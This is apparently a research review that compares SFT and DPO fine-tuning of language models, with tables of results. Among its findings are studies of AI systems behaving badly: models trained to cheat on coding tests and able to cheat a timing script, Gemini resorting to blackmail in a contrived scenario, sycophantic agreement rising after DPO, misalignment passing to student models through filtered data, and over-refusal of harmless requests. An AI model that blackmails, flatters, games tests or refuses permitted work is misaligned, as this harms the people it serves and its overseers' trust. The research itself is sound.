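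They looked for signs of this in Gemma using the logit lens, which converts each layer's activations into the tokens they would predict. On one harmful question, the later layers of the DPO model predicted words such as "not" and "sure", while those of the ORPO model predicted words related to the harmful request. The later layers of the model trained with SFT and LoRA still predicted words of apology, much as they had before training.

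The last result is evidence against a simple version of the explanation. The SFT model was trained on unsafe answers token by token, yet it kept more of its refusals than the DPO model did. Gemma's scores over all 1,900 questions show the same pattern, at 0.09 for SFT with LoRA and 0.23 for DPO. Full SFT raised Gemma's score to 0.51, so the effect of imitation also depends on how much of the model it can change.

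### Restoring refusals

Zhang and colleagues then tried to restore safe behaviour in the altered Llama and Gemma models, using samples from two public safety datasets. They conclude that DPO is the best method for this. On Llama, it usually reduced unsafe answers the most, but not when the damage came from SFT with LoRA or QLoRA, two of the most common kinds of SFT. QLoRA is a version of LoRA that compresses the original weights to save memory. On Gemma, only ORPO had done much damage, and several methods partly repaired it.

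Restoring safety also lowered general ability. With the larger safety dataset, Safe-RLHF, DPO lowered it more than any other method, mainly in Llama. SFT with LoRA on the other dataset, HH-RLHF, also lowered one Llama model's ability score from 77.5 to 55.8.

DPO's success may again come from comparing answers rather than imitating them. In publicly available safety data, the chosen answer may be only slightly safer than the rejected one, and so a poor example to imitate. In support of this, Gemma models that had kept nearly all their safe behaviour gave more unsafe answers after "restoration" with LoRA, QLoRA or ORPO. If the chosen answers were less cautious than Gemma's own, imitating them would have made the models less safe, much as SFT on a weaker model's answers lowered benchmark scores in experiments by Geng and colleagues.

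Other results suggest that imitation is less of an obstacle. In a separate experiment with Llama, ORPO both removed and restored safe behaviour. The method was the same each time, so the differences in how well it restored safe behaviour came from the data. Restoration worked well with Safe-RLHF, despite the SFT term in ORPO's loss, but the first round with HH-RLHF lowered the unsafety score only from 0.74 to 0.63. Reusing the pairs from the removal stage with their labels swapped worked best.

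In the main comparison, Zhang and colleagues used different data for removal and restoration, so the finding that SFT is better at one and DPO at the other could reflect which data suited each method. Running both methods in both directions on the same pairs, swapping the labels to reverse direction, would test this. The content of the pairs would still matter, because likelihood displacement can cause DPO to reduce refusals even when it is meant to increase them.

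### Whether rejected examples are necessary

Fine-tuning on a narrow harmful task can make a model behave badly on unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. Kolář (2026), in *Emergent Alignment*, tried to prevent it while Qwen3-4B was learning to cheat on coding tasks. The training loss was

L = L_SFT + 0.1 · L_DPO

where the SFT term taught the coding task and the DPO term was meant to keep the model's other behaviour ethical. During training, a frozen copy of the model judged whether answers were ethical. Answers that failed became the rejected half of new preference pairs, with a newly generated ethical alternative as the chosen half.

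A larger Qwen model judged the alignment of answers to 24 harmless questions, scoring them out of 100. Over five runs, the average was 91 with the DPO term and 85 with no alignment step, and performance on the coding task was almost the same. The gap is hard to interpret because Kolář found that the judge gave 85 or 90 to some answers it disagreed with, even though they showed no misalignment by human standards. Representation engineering, which steers a model through its internal activations, also appeared to help, with a score of 90.

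Kolář also reports that steering with SFT alone, without negative examples, was unsuccessful, and calls the negative examples critical. The paper gives no scores for those runs. Even if they failed completely, adding the DPO term introduced both the unethical answers and a new loss, so the comparison can't separate their effects. A run that lowered the probability of the same unethical answers, without pairs or a reference model, would help to separate them. If it worked as well as DPO, the negative data would account for most of the improvement.

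SFT can repair emergent misalignment without negative examples. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which the researchers trained models on harmful answers from one of 12 combinations of topic and task, such as medical advice or summaries of sports texts. They then ran ordinary SFT on good answers from one combination at a time. With Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, most repairs brought misaligned answers close to zero on a broad set of 240 prompts, even when the good answers came from a different task than the harmful ones.

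The two studies used SFT on different problems. Kolář's model was still training on the harmful task, with ten times the weight on that loss, while the DPO term was meant to limit the side effects. In the repair experiments, the harmful training had already stopped. Askin and colleagues suggest that extensive earlier safety training may also have made their models easier to repair. They didn't test DPO, so their results can't show whether rejected examples would have made the repair faster or more durable.

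### Gemini after SFT alone

In an informal 2026 post, Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team studied much larger models. They took the pre-trained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, applied only SFT on Gemini's own data mixture, and compared the results with the production models, which had also gone through later stages such as reinforcement learning.

The tests covered choices in ethical dilemmas, signs that the model had recognised an evaluation, unsafe answers to harmful requests, and refusals of harmless requests that looked harmful. In another test, the model had to speed up a program and could cheat the script that timed it. The team also checked for unwanted behaviour on 50,000 anonymised user prompts, but warns that many of the flagged cases were probably false alarms.

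The SFT-only and production models gave very similar results, which surprised the team. They conclude that most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties come from pre-training and SFT together. They do not extend this claim to other model families, and they note that future versions of Gemini may differ.

The study compared SFT with the whole of the later pipeline and did not test DPO separately, so it can't show what DPO would have done in place of SFT, or what a DPO stage aimed at these behaviours would add. The later stages may have changed little on these tests because their data targeted other skills, just as ordinary preference pairs barely changed opinions when the chosen and rejected answers took similar stances.

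SFT can also pass on behaviour that another method produced. If a model trained with reinforcement learning writes the SFT answers, the new model can learn its habits by imitating those answers. The tests would then correctly show that the new model acquired the behaviour during SFT, although reinforcement learning produced it in the first model.

### Why filtering SFT data can fail

In a follow-up post, Google DeepMind's team reports that when SFT gives a model an unwanted trait, deleting the examples that display it often works surprisingly poorly. The team studied three traits of Gemini after SFT: expressing negative emotion when repeatedly told it was wrong, doubting that the year was really 2026, and resorting to blackmail in a highly contrived scenario.

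To trace these traits, the team trained the pre-trained Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's SFT data and varied which model had written the answers. Date confusion and blackmail remained with answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not with Olmo 3's original answers, which came from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. Tests with answers from two other models also suggested that these two traits depend on which model wrote the answers. Negative emotion depended little on the answering model but fell when the prompts changed, so it probably had a different source.

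The next experiments changed only part of the data. In 734 of the 10,000 examples, Gemini's answer or the original Olmo answer mentioned a date. The table shows the results when the team treated these examples differently from the rest.

| Examples that mention a date | All other examples | Date confusion after SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini answers | Olmo answers | Present |
| Olmo answers | Gemini answers | Absent |
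| Deleted | Gemini answers | Present |

Replacing the answers removed the trait, while deleting the same examples had almost no effect. The same was true of blackmail, tested with 540 examples involving role-play. The team suggests that after deletion the model still learns the behaviour from related behaviour in the remaining Gemini answers, but has not identified which answers are responsible.

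One reason may be that deleting an answer gives the model no training signal to discourage the trait, whereas replacing it trains the model to respond differently in the same situation. DPO also lets developers keep the unwanted answer and label it as rejected, but the team didn't test this.

Blackmail was especially hard to confine to one part of the data. It became more common when Gemini's answers replaced the Olmo answers to just 89 prompts from a safety dataset, each refused by at least one of the two models. Training on examples that seem useful for teaching refusals can therefore make an unrelated harmful behaviour more common.

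Askin and colleagues found a larger failure of filtering when they used deliberately misaligned teachers. The teachers answered harmless prompts, and another model removed any answers that looked misaligned, using a stricter standard than in the final tests. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave misaligned answers 6.7 per cent of the time before training and 57.6 per cent after SFT on the filtered data, compared with 83.3 per cent for the teachers. The student's rate was 25.6 per cent when the training data consisted of answers to mathematics problems.

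In those experiments, the teacher and student started as the same model, which makes "subliminal learning" more likely, where a trait passes through data that seems unrelated to it. Google DeepMind's team thinks this is unlikely to explain its own results, because Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash started from different weights. Filtering may therefore fail for more than one reason.

A teacher can also pass on misalignment when the student doesn't imitate its text. Askin and colleagues also used on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own answers and the teacher supplies only the probabilities it would have given to those tokens. The student's rate of misaligned answers rose to 67.2 per cent, higher than with SFT. DPO labels often come from another model too, so a misaligned labeller might pass on its traits even if it wrote none of the answers, but neither study tested this.

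## Effects on variety of output and on earlier abilities

Fine-tuning can narrow the range of answers a model gives to the same prompt. It can also damage skills that the training data don't cover, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Either can happen while scores on the target task rise.

### What the two losses predict about variety

A model that fits its SFT data well produces output as varied as its training examples. DPO with a small β concentrates probability on the few answers most strongly preferred over the alternatives.

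Entropy measures how varied a model's answers are. In the earlier three-answer example, SFT on the chosen answers gives probabilities of 0.60, 0.05 and 0.35. Their entropy is 0.82, the same as for an even choice among 2.3 answers. DPO with β at 0.1 brings the entropy close to zero, because the model almost always writes the same answer.

Both predictions can be wrong, depending on the training data. SFT on answers from one repetitive teacher should make a model repetitive. DPO can make a model more varied if the chosen answers are rarer than the rejected ones. Tan, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching*, mention a variant called DivPO that deliberately builds its pairs this way.

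### How researchers measure variety

Two answers can have the same meaning but different wording, such as "It is blue" and "Blue is its colour". Measures of distinct wording count how many short word sequences are unique across a set of answers. Self-BLEU measures how much these sequences overlap, so a higher score means less variety.

To measure how much answers differ in meaning, researchers use a separate network to convert each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. They then average the distance between pairs of embeddings. The Vendi score uses the same comparisons to calculate an effective number of different answers. If 16 answers form two groups of eight, identical within each group and unrelated between them, the score is 2.

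For problems with a checkable solution, researchers can also compare how many a model solves in one try with how many it solves in several. Suppose one model has a 50 per cent chance of solving each problem, while another always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest. Both solve half the problems on average in one try. With 16 tries at each problem, the first model solves nearly all of them and the second still solves half.

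### Where Olmo 3 loses variety

The developers of Olmo 3 released a model after every training stage, so outsiders can see where variety falls. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, 2026) sampled 16 answers per prompt from three lines of the seven-billion-parameter models, on 15 tasks that included summaries, code, stories and contested opinions. Think models write out their reasoning before answering, Instruct models answer directly, and RL-Zero models go from the base model to reinforcement learning without SFT or DPO. RL-Zero models kept 93 per cent of the base model's variety in meaning on average, but solved far fewer GSM8K problems in one try than Think or Instruct. The table gives the change in distinct meaning in final answers, excluding the reasoning, at each stage for Think and Instruct, in percentage points of the base model's level.

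| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

SFT seems to remove the most variety from Think, leaving 38 per cent of the base model's. Instruct's SFT stage started from the Think model after SFT and raised variety from 38 to 62 per cent of the base model's. SFT seems to remove the most variety from Instruct too only when the result of this stage is compared with the base model.

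The two SFT stages used the same loss but very different data. Think's data came from two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, while Instruct's came from more sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. The broader data are a likely reason for the recovery, but Karouzos and colleagues acknowledge that it may also come from giving a narrowed model further training.

DPO removed much more variety from Instruct than from Think, which Karouzos and colleagues attribute mainly to Think having little left to lose. But Instruct also lost a larger share of its remaining variety, 37 per cent compared with about 10 per cent for Think, so this can't be the whole explanation. They also suggest that once a model has narrowed, the chosen and rejected answers are both close to what it would write, which leaves DPO little to act on. However, many of the pairs came from other models, and narrowing the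 trained model wouldn't make those answers more alike. The preference data may explain part of the gap, because Instruct's DPO stage included extra pairs, some from longer conversations and some judged by GPT models.

Earlier studies attributed the loss of variety in storytelling to DPO and the loss in reasoning to SFT. Both findings could be right for the data those studies used. In Olmo 3, the data seem to have affected the stage at which variety fell more than how much remained at the end, since Think and Instruct both finished at about a third of the base model's level.

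Whether variety rises or falls also depends on how it is measured. On story prompts, Think's score for distinct wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80 between the base model and the final one, while its score for distinct meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The final model used more varied language to tell more similar stories. A language model acting as judge still preferred those stories to the base model's more than 97 per cent of the time.

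Some of the lost variety was mistakes. On GSM8K, the base model solved 56 per cent of problems in one try and the final Think model solved 93 per cent, but every model solved 94 to 97 per cent within 16 tries. Karouzos and colleagues measured variety again among correct answers only, to separate the loss of mistakes from the loss of alternative correct answers. The share of the drop that remained was 83 per cent on IFEval, 57 to 64 per cent on mathematics, and less than 10 per cent on HumanEval, a set of programming problems.

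This check isn't possible for contested opinions, where Think's answers to PRISM prompts lost 78 per cent of their variety. Making the Think models answer without reasoning first did not restore variety, so the loss doesn't come from the reasoning format.

### Teachers' comments and mathematics problems

Tan and colleagues compared DPO with SFT on writing comments on school essays, with examples from 61 teachers, and on writing mathematics problems like those in a published curriculum. SFT trained on texts written by people. DPO used the same texts as the chosen answers and paired each with a rejected one written by a model. The table gives similarity scores after masking details such as names, numbers and quotations. Lower scores mean more variety.

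| Source | Comments, wording | Comments, meaning | Problems, wording | Problems, meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.318 | 0.257 | 0.602 | 0.479 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.591 | 0.408 | 0.825 | 0.647 |
| Llama after SFT | 0.553 | 0.392 | 0.784 | 0.567 |
| Llama after DPO | 0.784 | 0.417 | 0.615 | 0.567 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.652 | 0.390 | 0.939 | 0.765 |
| Qwen after SFT | 0.438 | 0.278 | 0.892 | 0.645 |
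| Qwen after DPO | 0.627 | 0.367 | 0.810 | 0.608 |

SFT on teachers' essay comments made the models copy the teachers' phrasing and overuse several of their strategies. Questions appeared in 41.5 per cent of the models' comments, compared with 27 per cent of the teachers'. Criticism appeared in 29 per cent compared with 19, and praise in 27 per cent compared with 22. The models also repeated three-word phrases three to four times as often as the teachers, relying on stock lines such as "Why is this relevant?"

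A model that matched its data perfectly would not overshoot like this. Part of the excess may come from the analysis, which excluded comments that failed a quality check, including about a quarter of the SFT comments. A stock question can pass this check regardless of what the essay contains.

DPO largely preserved the mix of strategies that the models used before training, although Llama's wording became more repetitive. The training loss fell sharply almost immediately, because teachers and models write so differently that the two responses in each pair were easy to tell apart by style. DPO also used a twentieth of SFT's learning rate and one pass through the data instead of two. When Tan and colleagues tried a higher rate for DPO, training became unstable and the models wrote malformed text.

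For the mathematics problems, SFT and DPO used the same learning rate, though SFT again made two passes over the data and DPO one. DPO increased the variety of wording more than SFT did in both models, contrary to the simple prediction. The chosen problems were written by humans and the rejected ones by a model, so the pairs probably favoured variety.

The gain was partly superficial. Only 76 per cent of Llama's problems were solvable after DPO, compared with 95 per cent after SFT. Of the trained models' acceptable problems, 96 per cent still required students to compute an answer or construct something such as a graph or an equation.

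### Forgetting after SFT and after DPO

The largest direct comparison of forgetting is *CapTrack*, which covers seven chat models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with up to 80 billion parameters. Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) trained the models on legal or medical data mixed with general data, then retested them on abilities ranging from mathematics to tool use. SFT caused the most forgetting in both fields. Llama's scores on tests in other languages fell by up to 29 per cent after SFT and by about 9 per cent after DPO.

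The SFT and DPO runs used different datasets, so Thede and colleagues repeated DPO under matched conditions. The average loss with DPO was 2.71 per cent in one version and 2.43 per cent in the other, compared with 12.66 per cent for SFT. The mix of data is therefore unlikely to explain most of the gap.

Their definition of forgetting is broad, however, and includes changes in default behaviour, such as a 39 per cent fall in verbosity for Gemma after SFT. If the training examples were short, Gemma may have learned to write short answers without losing the ability to write long ones.

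A method can also appear to preserve earlier abilities because it teaches the model less. When Thede and colleagues blended the SFT models' weights with the original weights, the models forgot less but also performed worse on legal tasks. Lowering the LoRA rank had the same two effects. *Thomson* (2026) reports that simple SFT quickly damaged general abilities, even with a broad mixture that included general data, while DPO was much more robust. This comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the loss function from the effect of how much the model changed.

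### On-policy data and incorrect answers

Models seem to forget less when they are trained on their own new answers than when they are trained with SFT. Methods that train on these answers often also make incorrect answers less likely. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) separated these two features, the use of the model's own answers and the training against incorrect ones, by training Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on science questions with four methods.

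| Source of answers | Correct answers only | Correct and incorrect answers |
|---|---|---|
| The model, during training | 1–0 Reinforce | GRPO |
| A fixed outside source | SFT | SimPO |

1–0 Reinforce amounts to SFT on the correct answers among the model's latest samples. It preserved earlier abilities about as well as GRPO, while SimPO caused about as much forgetting as SFT. The amount of forgetting therefore depended on where the training answers came from, and lowering the probability of incorrect answers made little difference.

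Shenfeld and colleagues' experiment included only one offline preference method, SimPO, and did not test DPO. Unlike DPO, SimPO has no reference model, and this difference could affect forgetting. The result is good evidence that rejected answers from an outside source don't prevent forgetting by themselves, but it doesn't show whether DPO's reference model prevents it.

The best predictor of forgetting they found was the KL divergence between the original and trained models on the new task, averaged over the original model's answers. It accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting in a small image experiment and 71 per cent with language models. Measures of weight change accounted for 34 to 58 per cent in the image experiment.

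The image experiment also shows that SFT can avoid forgetting when its training labels are close to what the model already outputs. A small network learned to label handwritten digits as even or odd, and any even digit counted as a correct label for an even image. Suppose that, for an image of a 4, the network assigns a probability of 0.6 to "4", 0.2 to "8" and 0.2 to odd digits. The nearest fully correct distribution assigns 0.75 to "4" and 0.25 to "8". Training the network to answer "0" would move it much further from its starting point. When the labels were chosen to keep the network as close as possible to that starting point, SFT caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did.

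Other work supports the importance of on-policy data. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) attributes reinforcement learning's advantage over SFT mainly to on-policy data rather than a KL penalty, and finds that sampling new answers at the start of each epoch may be enough. *Towards On-Policy SFT* (2026) reports less forgetting when the SFT data are closer to what the model would write.

### Whether DPO's loss protects earlier abilities

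Lin and Han (2026), in *Surgical Post-Training*, argue that the reference model matters as well as the data. They collected about 4,000 mathematics solutions that Qwen3-8B had got wrong and had Gemini 2.5 Pro correct each one with as few edits as possible. DPO used the corrected solutions as chosen answers and the originals as rejected ones. A control called Reward-SFT removed the rejected answer from the DPO loss, leaving

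L = −E[log σ(β log[π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x)])]

They also proposed a method called SPoT, which keeps the reference model but uses separate terms to raise the chosen answer's implicit reward and lower the rejected answer's. In the table, GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions, and Connect Four tests reasoning in the board game.

| Training | Mathematics | GPQA | Connect Four | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
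| None | 46.8 | 48.9 | 10.9 | 83.0 |
| SFT on corrected solutions | 50.5 | 47.3 | 14.1 | 80.0 |
| Reward-SFT | 45.3 | 49.2 | 35.2 | 83.7 |
| DPO | 46.9 | 48.9 | 31.8 | 84.7 |
| SPoT | 52.1 | 46.8 | 36.0 | 84.8 |

SFT lowered the IFEval score by 3 points, while Reward-SFT and DPO slightly raised it. Reward-SFT used no rejected answers, so they can't explain why its score didn't fall. Lin and Han attribute the difference to the weight in the loss, which shrinks as a chosen answer's probability rises above the reference model's. They compare this to stopping training early on each example. If they are right, the loss protects earlier abilities by limiting how far the model moves, so the two explanations are compatible.

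The training was meant to improve the mathematics score, but neither Reward-SFT nor DPO did so. SFT's IFEval score fell steadily during training, so stopping SFT earlier would also have reduced the damage, though its mathematics score would have improved less.

SPoT is better evidence that the form of the loss matters, because it improved mathematical performance more than SFT did and still raised the IFEval score. It didn't preserve all earlier abilities, since the GPQA score fell by 2.1 points with SPoT, compared with 1.6 with SFT. SPoT also isn't DPO, so its success doesn't show that DPO could teach a model as much as SFT while causing less forgetting.

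A simpler explanation for at least some of DPO's advantage is that developers often run it at low learning rates, and Nikolich and colleagues found small weight updates at those rates. None of these studies compared SFT and DPO at equal gains on the new task or at equal KL divergence from the starting model. Without such a comparison, the results are evidence that DPO causes less forgetting as developers usually run it, but only weak evidence that its loss protects abilities other than by changing the model less.

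## Training with SFT first and DPO second

Developers usually run SFT before DPO because DPO mainly adjusts a model's choice among answers it can already write. Scores often rise after the DPO stage, but few studies separate the effect of DPO itself from the effect of additional training.

### What SFT supplies to DPO

SFT teaches the model the format of an answer, including where to stop. A preference pair contains little information about format if both of its answers are well formed.

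SFT also gives DPO a sensible reference model. Suppose a base model gives a clear, correct answer once in 1,000 tries, and the same model after SFT gives one 200 times in 1,000. If DPO then multiplies the odds of such an answer by 20, the base model will give one about 2 per cent of the time and the SFT model about 83 per cent.

Finally, SFT gives developers a model that can write plausible answers for people or software to compare. If the preference pairs come from elsewhere, SFT on similar text makes those answers more probable, which should weaken the squeezing effect. Sampling answers from the SFT model is risky because the model may have memorised its training answers. In one version of an experiment on continuing Shakespeare's sonnets, Feng and Yang guarded against this by using half the sonnets for SFT and building preference pairs only from the other half.

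### Olmo 3 stage by stage

Olmo 3 follows a recipe developed for Tülu 3. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on the earlier OLMo 2, describes the recipe's three stages: SFT, DPO on on-policy preference data, and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers software can check. The developers of OLMo 2 reused all three stages, and one of their SFT mixtures contained 939,104 prompts. In the tests by Geng and colleagues, DPO on Tülu 3's own preference data raised the SFT model's average score by about six points.

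Olmo 3's developers kept the order of the stages but changed the data. The table gives the approximate amounts of data for the seven-billion-parameter models, as reported by Karouzos and colleagues.

| Stage | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Base model | Think model after SFT |
| SFT | 2.3 million examples with written-out reasoning | 2.2 million examples without it, including some that call software functions |
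| DPO | 200,000 pairs | 260,000 pairs |
| Last stage | Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning |

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes DPO data that include 125,000 pairs in which Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen answer and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one. Another 125,000 pairs have labels from a GPT model. The model being trained wrote neither answer in the Qwen pairs, so DPO can work without on-policy answers.

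SFT and DPO draw on many of the same collections of prompts. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which reproduced both stages with a smaller set of 150,000 preference pairs, lists 302,406 SFT examples and 30,248 preference pairs from WildChat. For one set of mathematics problems, it lists 149,958 SFT examples and 14,728 preference pairs. In both cases, DPO uses the same kinds of request as SFT, with about a tenth as many examples.

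The step sizes differ far more. *WildTrace* (2026), a study of how to detect a model's training data, reran the Instruct recipe with two passes of SFT at a learning rate of 8 × 10⁻⁵ and one pass of DPO at 10⁻⁶. DPO's β was 5, which would keep a model very close to the reference under the standard objective. The value makes more sense if the loss averages log-probabilities over an answer's tokens, as some versions of DPO do. For a 200-token answer, a β of 5 would then have the same effect as 0.025 in the standard loss.

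*Olmo 3* reports consistent gains from all three stages of the Think recipe. Reinforcement learning improved the model more when it followed DPO than when it directly followed SFT, so part of DPO's benefit may appear only after reinforcement learning.

Some behaviours do not improve at every stage. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) measured how sharply Olmo 3 distinguished sound sources from unsound ones, using about 7,680 trials per stage. A score near zero means the model hardly distinguished between them.

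| After | Incoherent methods | Fabricated statistics |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.44 | 0.02 |
| DPO | 0.39 | 0.02 |
| Reinforcement learning, version 3.0 | 0.53 | 0.05 |
| Reinforcement learning, version 3.1 | 0.61 | 0.06 |

The score for spotting incoherent methods fell slightly after DPO and rose only with reinforcement learning, although the paper describes a steady improvement. The models barely responded to fabricated statistics at any stage.

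DPO also more than doubled Olmo 3's rate of sycophantic agreement, a tendency to side with the user whether or not the user is right, and the rate stayed high through reinforcement learning. DPO on the Qwen pairs alone produced a higher rate than DPO on the GPT-judged pairs alone, so the choice of pairs explains at least part of the increase.

### SFT, DPO and both on small models

Released models show what each stage did in one order. To find out whether the order matters, researchers also need a model trained with DPO alone. Feng and Yang trained one in their GPT-2 experiment on matching questions, and tried switching from SFT to DPO at two points.

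| Training | Epochs at the best checkpoint | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 9 SFT | 89.87% |
| DPO only | 7 DPO | 89.46% |
| Early switch | 3 SFT, 9 DPO | 89.77% |
| Late switch | 9 SFT, 5 DPO | 90.05% |

DPO alone did nearly as well as SFT because the two losses are almost the same on this task. The model computes one score for each of the two labels instead of writing text, and the correct label's score minus the wrong label's, z, determines both probabilities. The SFT loss is then −log σ(z), and the DPO loss, which the paper prints without a reference model, is −log σ(βz). The two would be identical if β were 1, and the value Feng and Yang used, 0.2, only rescales z. The result is therefore little evidence about whether DPO can replace SFT when a model has to write its answers.

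The best model beat SFT alone by 0.18 points, which is less than the variation between similar runs. While Feng and Yang were choosing β, their DPO runs from the same nine-epoch SFT checkpoint scored between 89.69 and 89.75 per cent, slightly below SFT alone. The later run, with the best of those settings, scored 90.05 per cent.

*Improving LLM Safety and Helpfulness using SFT and DPO* (Pant, 2025) compared the same three kinds of training on OPT-350M, a small pre-trained model that does write its answers. SFT used only the chosen answers from HH-RLHF, while DPO used both the chosen and rejected answers in each pair. A reward model scored each trained model's responses to 50 prompts about harmful topics and 50 ordinary requests for help.

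| Training | Harmless | Helpful | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 22% | 32% |
| SFT | 48% | 56% | 52% |
| DPO | 36% | 46% | 41% |
| SFT, then DPO | 44% | 66% | 55% |

According to the paper's abstract, the combination did best on every measure, but SFT alone had the highest harmlessness score. The differences are also small. With 50 prompts in each group, the combination gave five more helpful answers than SFT alone and two fewer harmless ones.

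DPO alone did worse than SFT on both measures, which fits the idea that a base model first has to learn how to answer. But the comparison was uneven, because SFT ran for two passes through the data, while DPO ran for one and used LoRA to save memory. Pant acknowledges that computing resources were limited and the dataset was noisy.

The harmlessness score is hard to interpret too. The same reward model scored both qualities, and an answer counted as harmless if it scored at least −3 and as helpful if it scored above −2. A rambling but innocent answer could therefore count as harmful if it scored below −3.

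### Code with and without a best solution

Yin and colleagues used their argument about correct and fast code to propose a rule for when DPO is worth adding. They expected SFT alone to be enough when tests can confirm that no other solution is better, and DPO after SFT to help when a better solution might always exist.

They tested this on six models with one to seven billion parameters, using separate preference pairs for each goal. Each efficiency pair, for example, matched the working solution that used the fewest processor instructions with the one that used the most. The table shows averages over the six models. Security is scored on a separate benchmark. The other scores are the percentage of 500 programming problems for which at least one of five attempts passed every test and met the goal.

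| Goal | Before | SFT | DPO | SFT, then DPO | Models in which adding DPO beat SFT alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 12.3 | 16.9 | 14.0 | 16.0 | 0 of 6 |
| Secure | 73.0 | 86.8 | 74.6 | 87.0 | 3 of 6 |
| Well structured | 10.8 | 14.5 | 11.5 | 13.6 | 0 of 6 |
| Efficient | 10.5 | 12.8 | 10.9 | 12.5 | 4 of 6 |
| Simple | 4.8 | 15.1 | 9.3 | 14.1 | 1 of 6 |
| Concise | 8.0 | 11.6 | 9.1 | 12.0 | 4 of 6 |

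The first three goals broadly fit the rule, since adding DPO lowered two averages and hardly changed the third. The last three fit less well. Adding DPO helped most models write efficient and concise code, but the average efficiency score fell because one model, Magicoder, dropped from 21.0 to 18.4. For simple code, SFT alone did better in five of the six models.

This is partly because a program had to be correct before it could count as efficient, simple or concise. Among correct programs, adding DPO raised the share that were concise in all six models and the share that were efficient in five. DPO thus seems to have improved the quality that the preference pairs targeted, but made programs somewhat less likely to be correct. Yin and colleagues suggest the same explanation for the results on simple code.

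The two-stage models also had more training. For correctness, SFT alone took 122 minutes and the full sequence took 344. The extra training could explain the higher scores, so the lower scores, which occurred despite it, are more informative.

### Adding expert data to each stage

A model called "SFT-only" may also have been trained with DPO. In *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data*, seven experts in fields such as ethics and Islamic jurisprudence wrote or approved answers that followed a set of Islamic ethical principles. The researchers trained three models with both SFT and DPO, starting from the same four-billion-parameter model. They used none of the experts' data for the baseline, used it only in the SFT stage for the "SFT-Only" model, and used it in both stages for the "SFT+DPO" model. Comparing the last two models therefore measures the effect of adding the experts' preference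 pairs to the DPO stage, rather than the effect of DPO itself.

The leaders of the three expert teams compared the models' answers to 150 new prompts without knowing which model had written each one. The table gives the results for the two models that used expert data.

| Prompts | Expert data in SFT only | Expert data in both stages | Tie | Both failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 20.9% | 28.0% | 36.4% | 14.7% |
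| Team 1's | 30.0% | 30.7% | 32.7% | 6.7% |
| Team 2's | 19.3% | 26.7% | 42.0% | 12.0% |
| Team 3's | 13.3% | 26.7% | 34.7% | 25.3% |

The overall difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.166). The difference was also not significant for any of the three teams' prompts, although on Team 3's prompts the assessors preferred the model with the extra pairs by two to one. The assessors agreed with each other on individual prompts little more than they would by chance.

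The experts' SFT data had a much clearer effect. This data made up about one in a thousand of the SFT examples, yet the resulting model won 51.3 per cent of comparisons with the baseline and lost 14.4 per cent. Its answers also averaged 340 words, compared with 152 for the baseline, and longer answers tended to win.

The pairs may have added so little because of how the researchers built them. They reused prompts from the expert SFT data, and an expert had written the chosen answer in 91 per cent of the pairs. The model had probably seen most of those answers in SFT, so the main new information was in the rejected ones.

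### When to end the SFT stage

Most of the benefit that SFT brings to DPO may come early in SFT. Wang and colleagues saved copies of a model at different points in SFT on UltraChat-200K, a set of about 200,000 conversations, and ran DPO on each. The scores after DPO rose quickly with the first SFT steps and then levelled off. Wang and colleagues put the turning point at about 150 steps, which at 128 examples per step is about 19,000 examples, or a tenth of the dataset. Sharma and colleagues also used only a tenth of their prompts for SFT before DPO.

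To explain this, Wang and colleagues point to the model's estimate, at the start of an answer, of the reward still to come. This estimate rose and levelled off over the same period. They calculate it by exponentiating the raw scores for the first token, adding the results and taking the logarithm. Adding the same number to every score would change the estimate without changing any probability, so its rise alone can't show that the model has learned a better reward.

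In the GPT-2 experiment, switching from SFT to DPO late scored 0.28 points higher than switching early, a gap small enough to be noise. A classifier doesn't have to learn a response format, so SFT may help it for a different reason than it helps a chat model.

The SFT checkpoint with the best score may not be the best starting point for DPO. Wang and colleagues also tried two variants of the SFT loss that limit how far the model moves from its starting point. With Mistral, the variant based on Pearson χ² scored 6.2 per cent on AlpacaEval 2 (adjusted for length) before DPO, compared with 6.7 per cent for ordinary SFT. After DPO, the variant scored 23.1 per cent and ordinary SFT scored 21.5 per cent.

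### A smaller SFT learning rate

The learning rate used in SFT can affect a model's scores more after DPO than before it. The table gives the scores before and after DPO from Wang and colleagues' experiment with a lower SFT rate. Arena-Hard, like AlpacaEval 2, uses a language model as the judge.

| Model | Stage | AlpacaEval 2, usual rate | AlpacaEval 2, lower rate | Arena-Hard, usual rate | Arena-Hard, lower rate |
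|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | After SFT | 5.8 | 6.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| Llama | After DPO | 17.3 | 19.4 | 19.7 | 21.1 |
| Mistral | After SFT | 5.7 | 6.7 | 1.6 | 3.1 |
| Mistral | After DPO | 15.6 | 21.5 | 11.7 | 21.6 |

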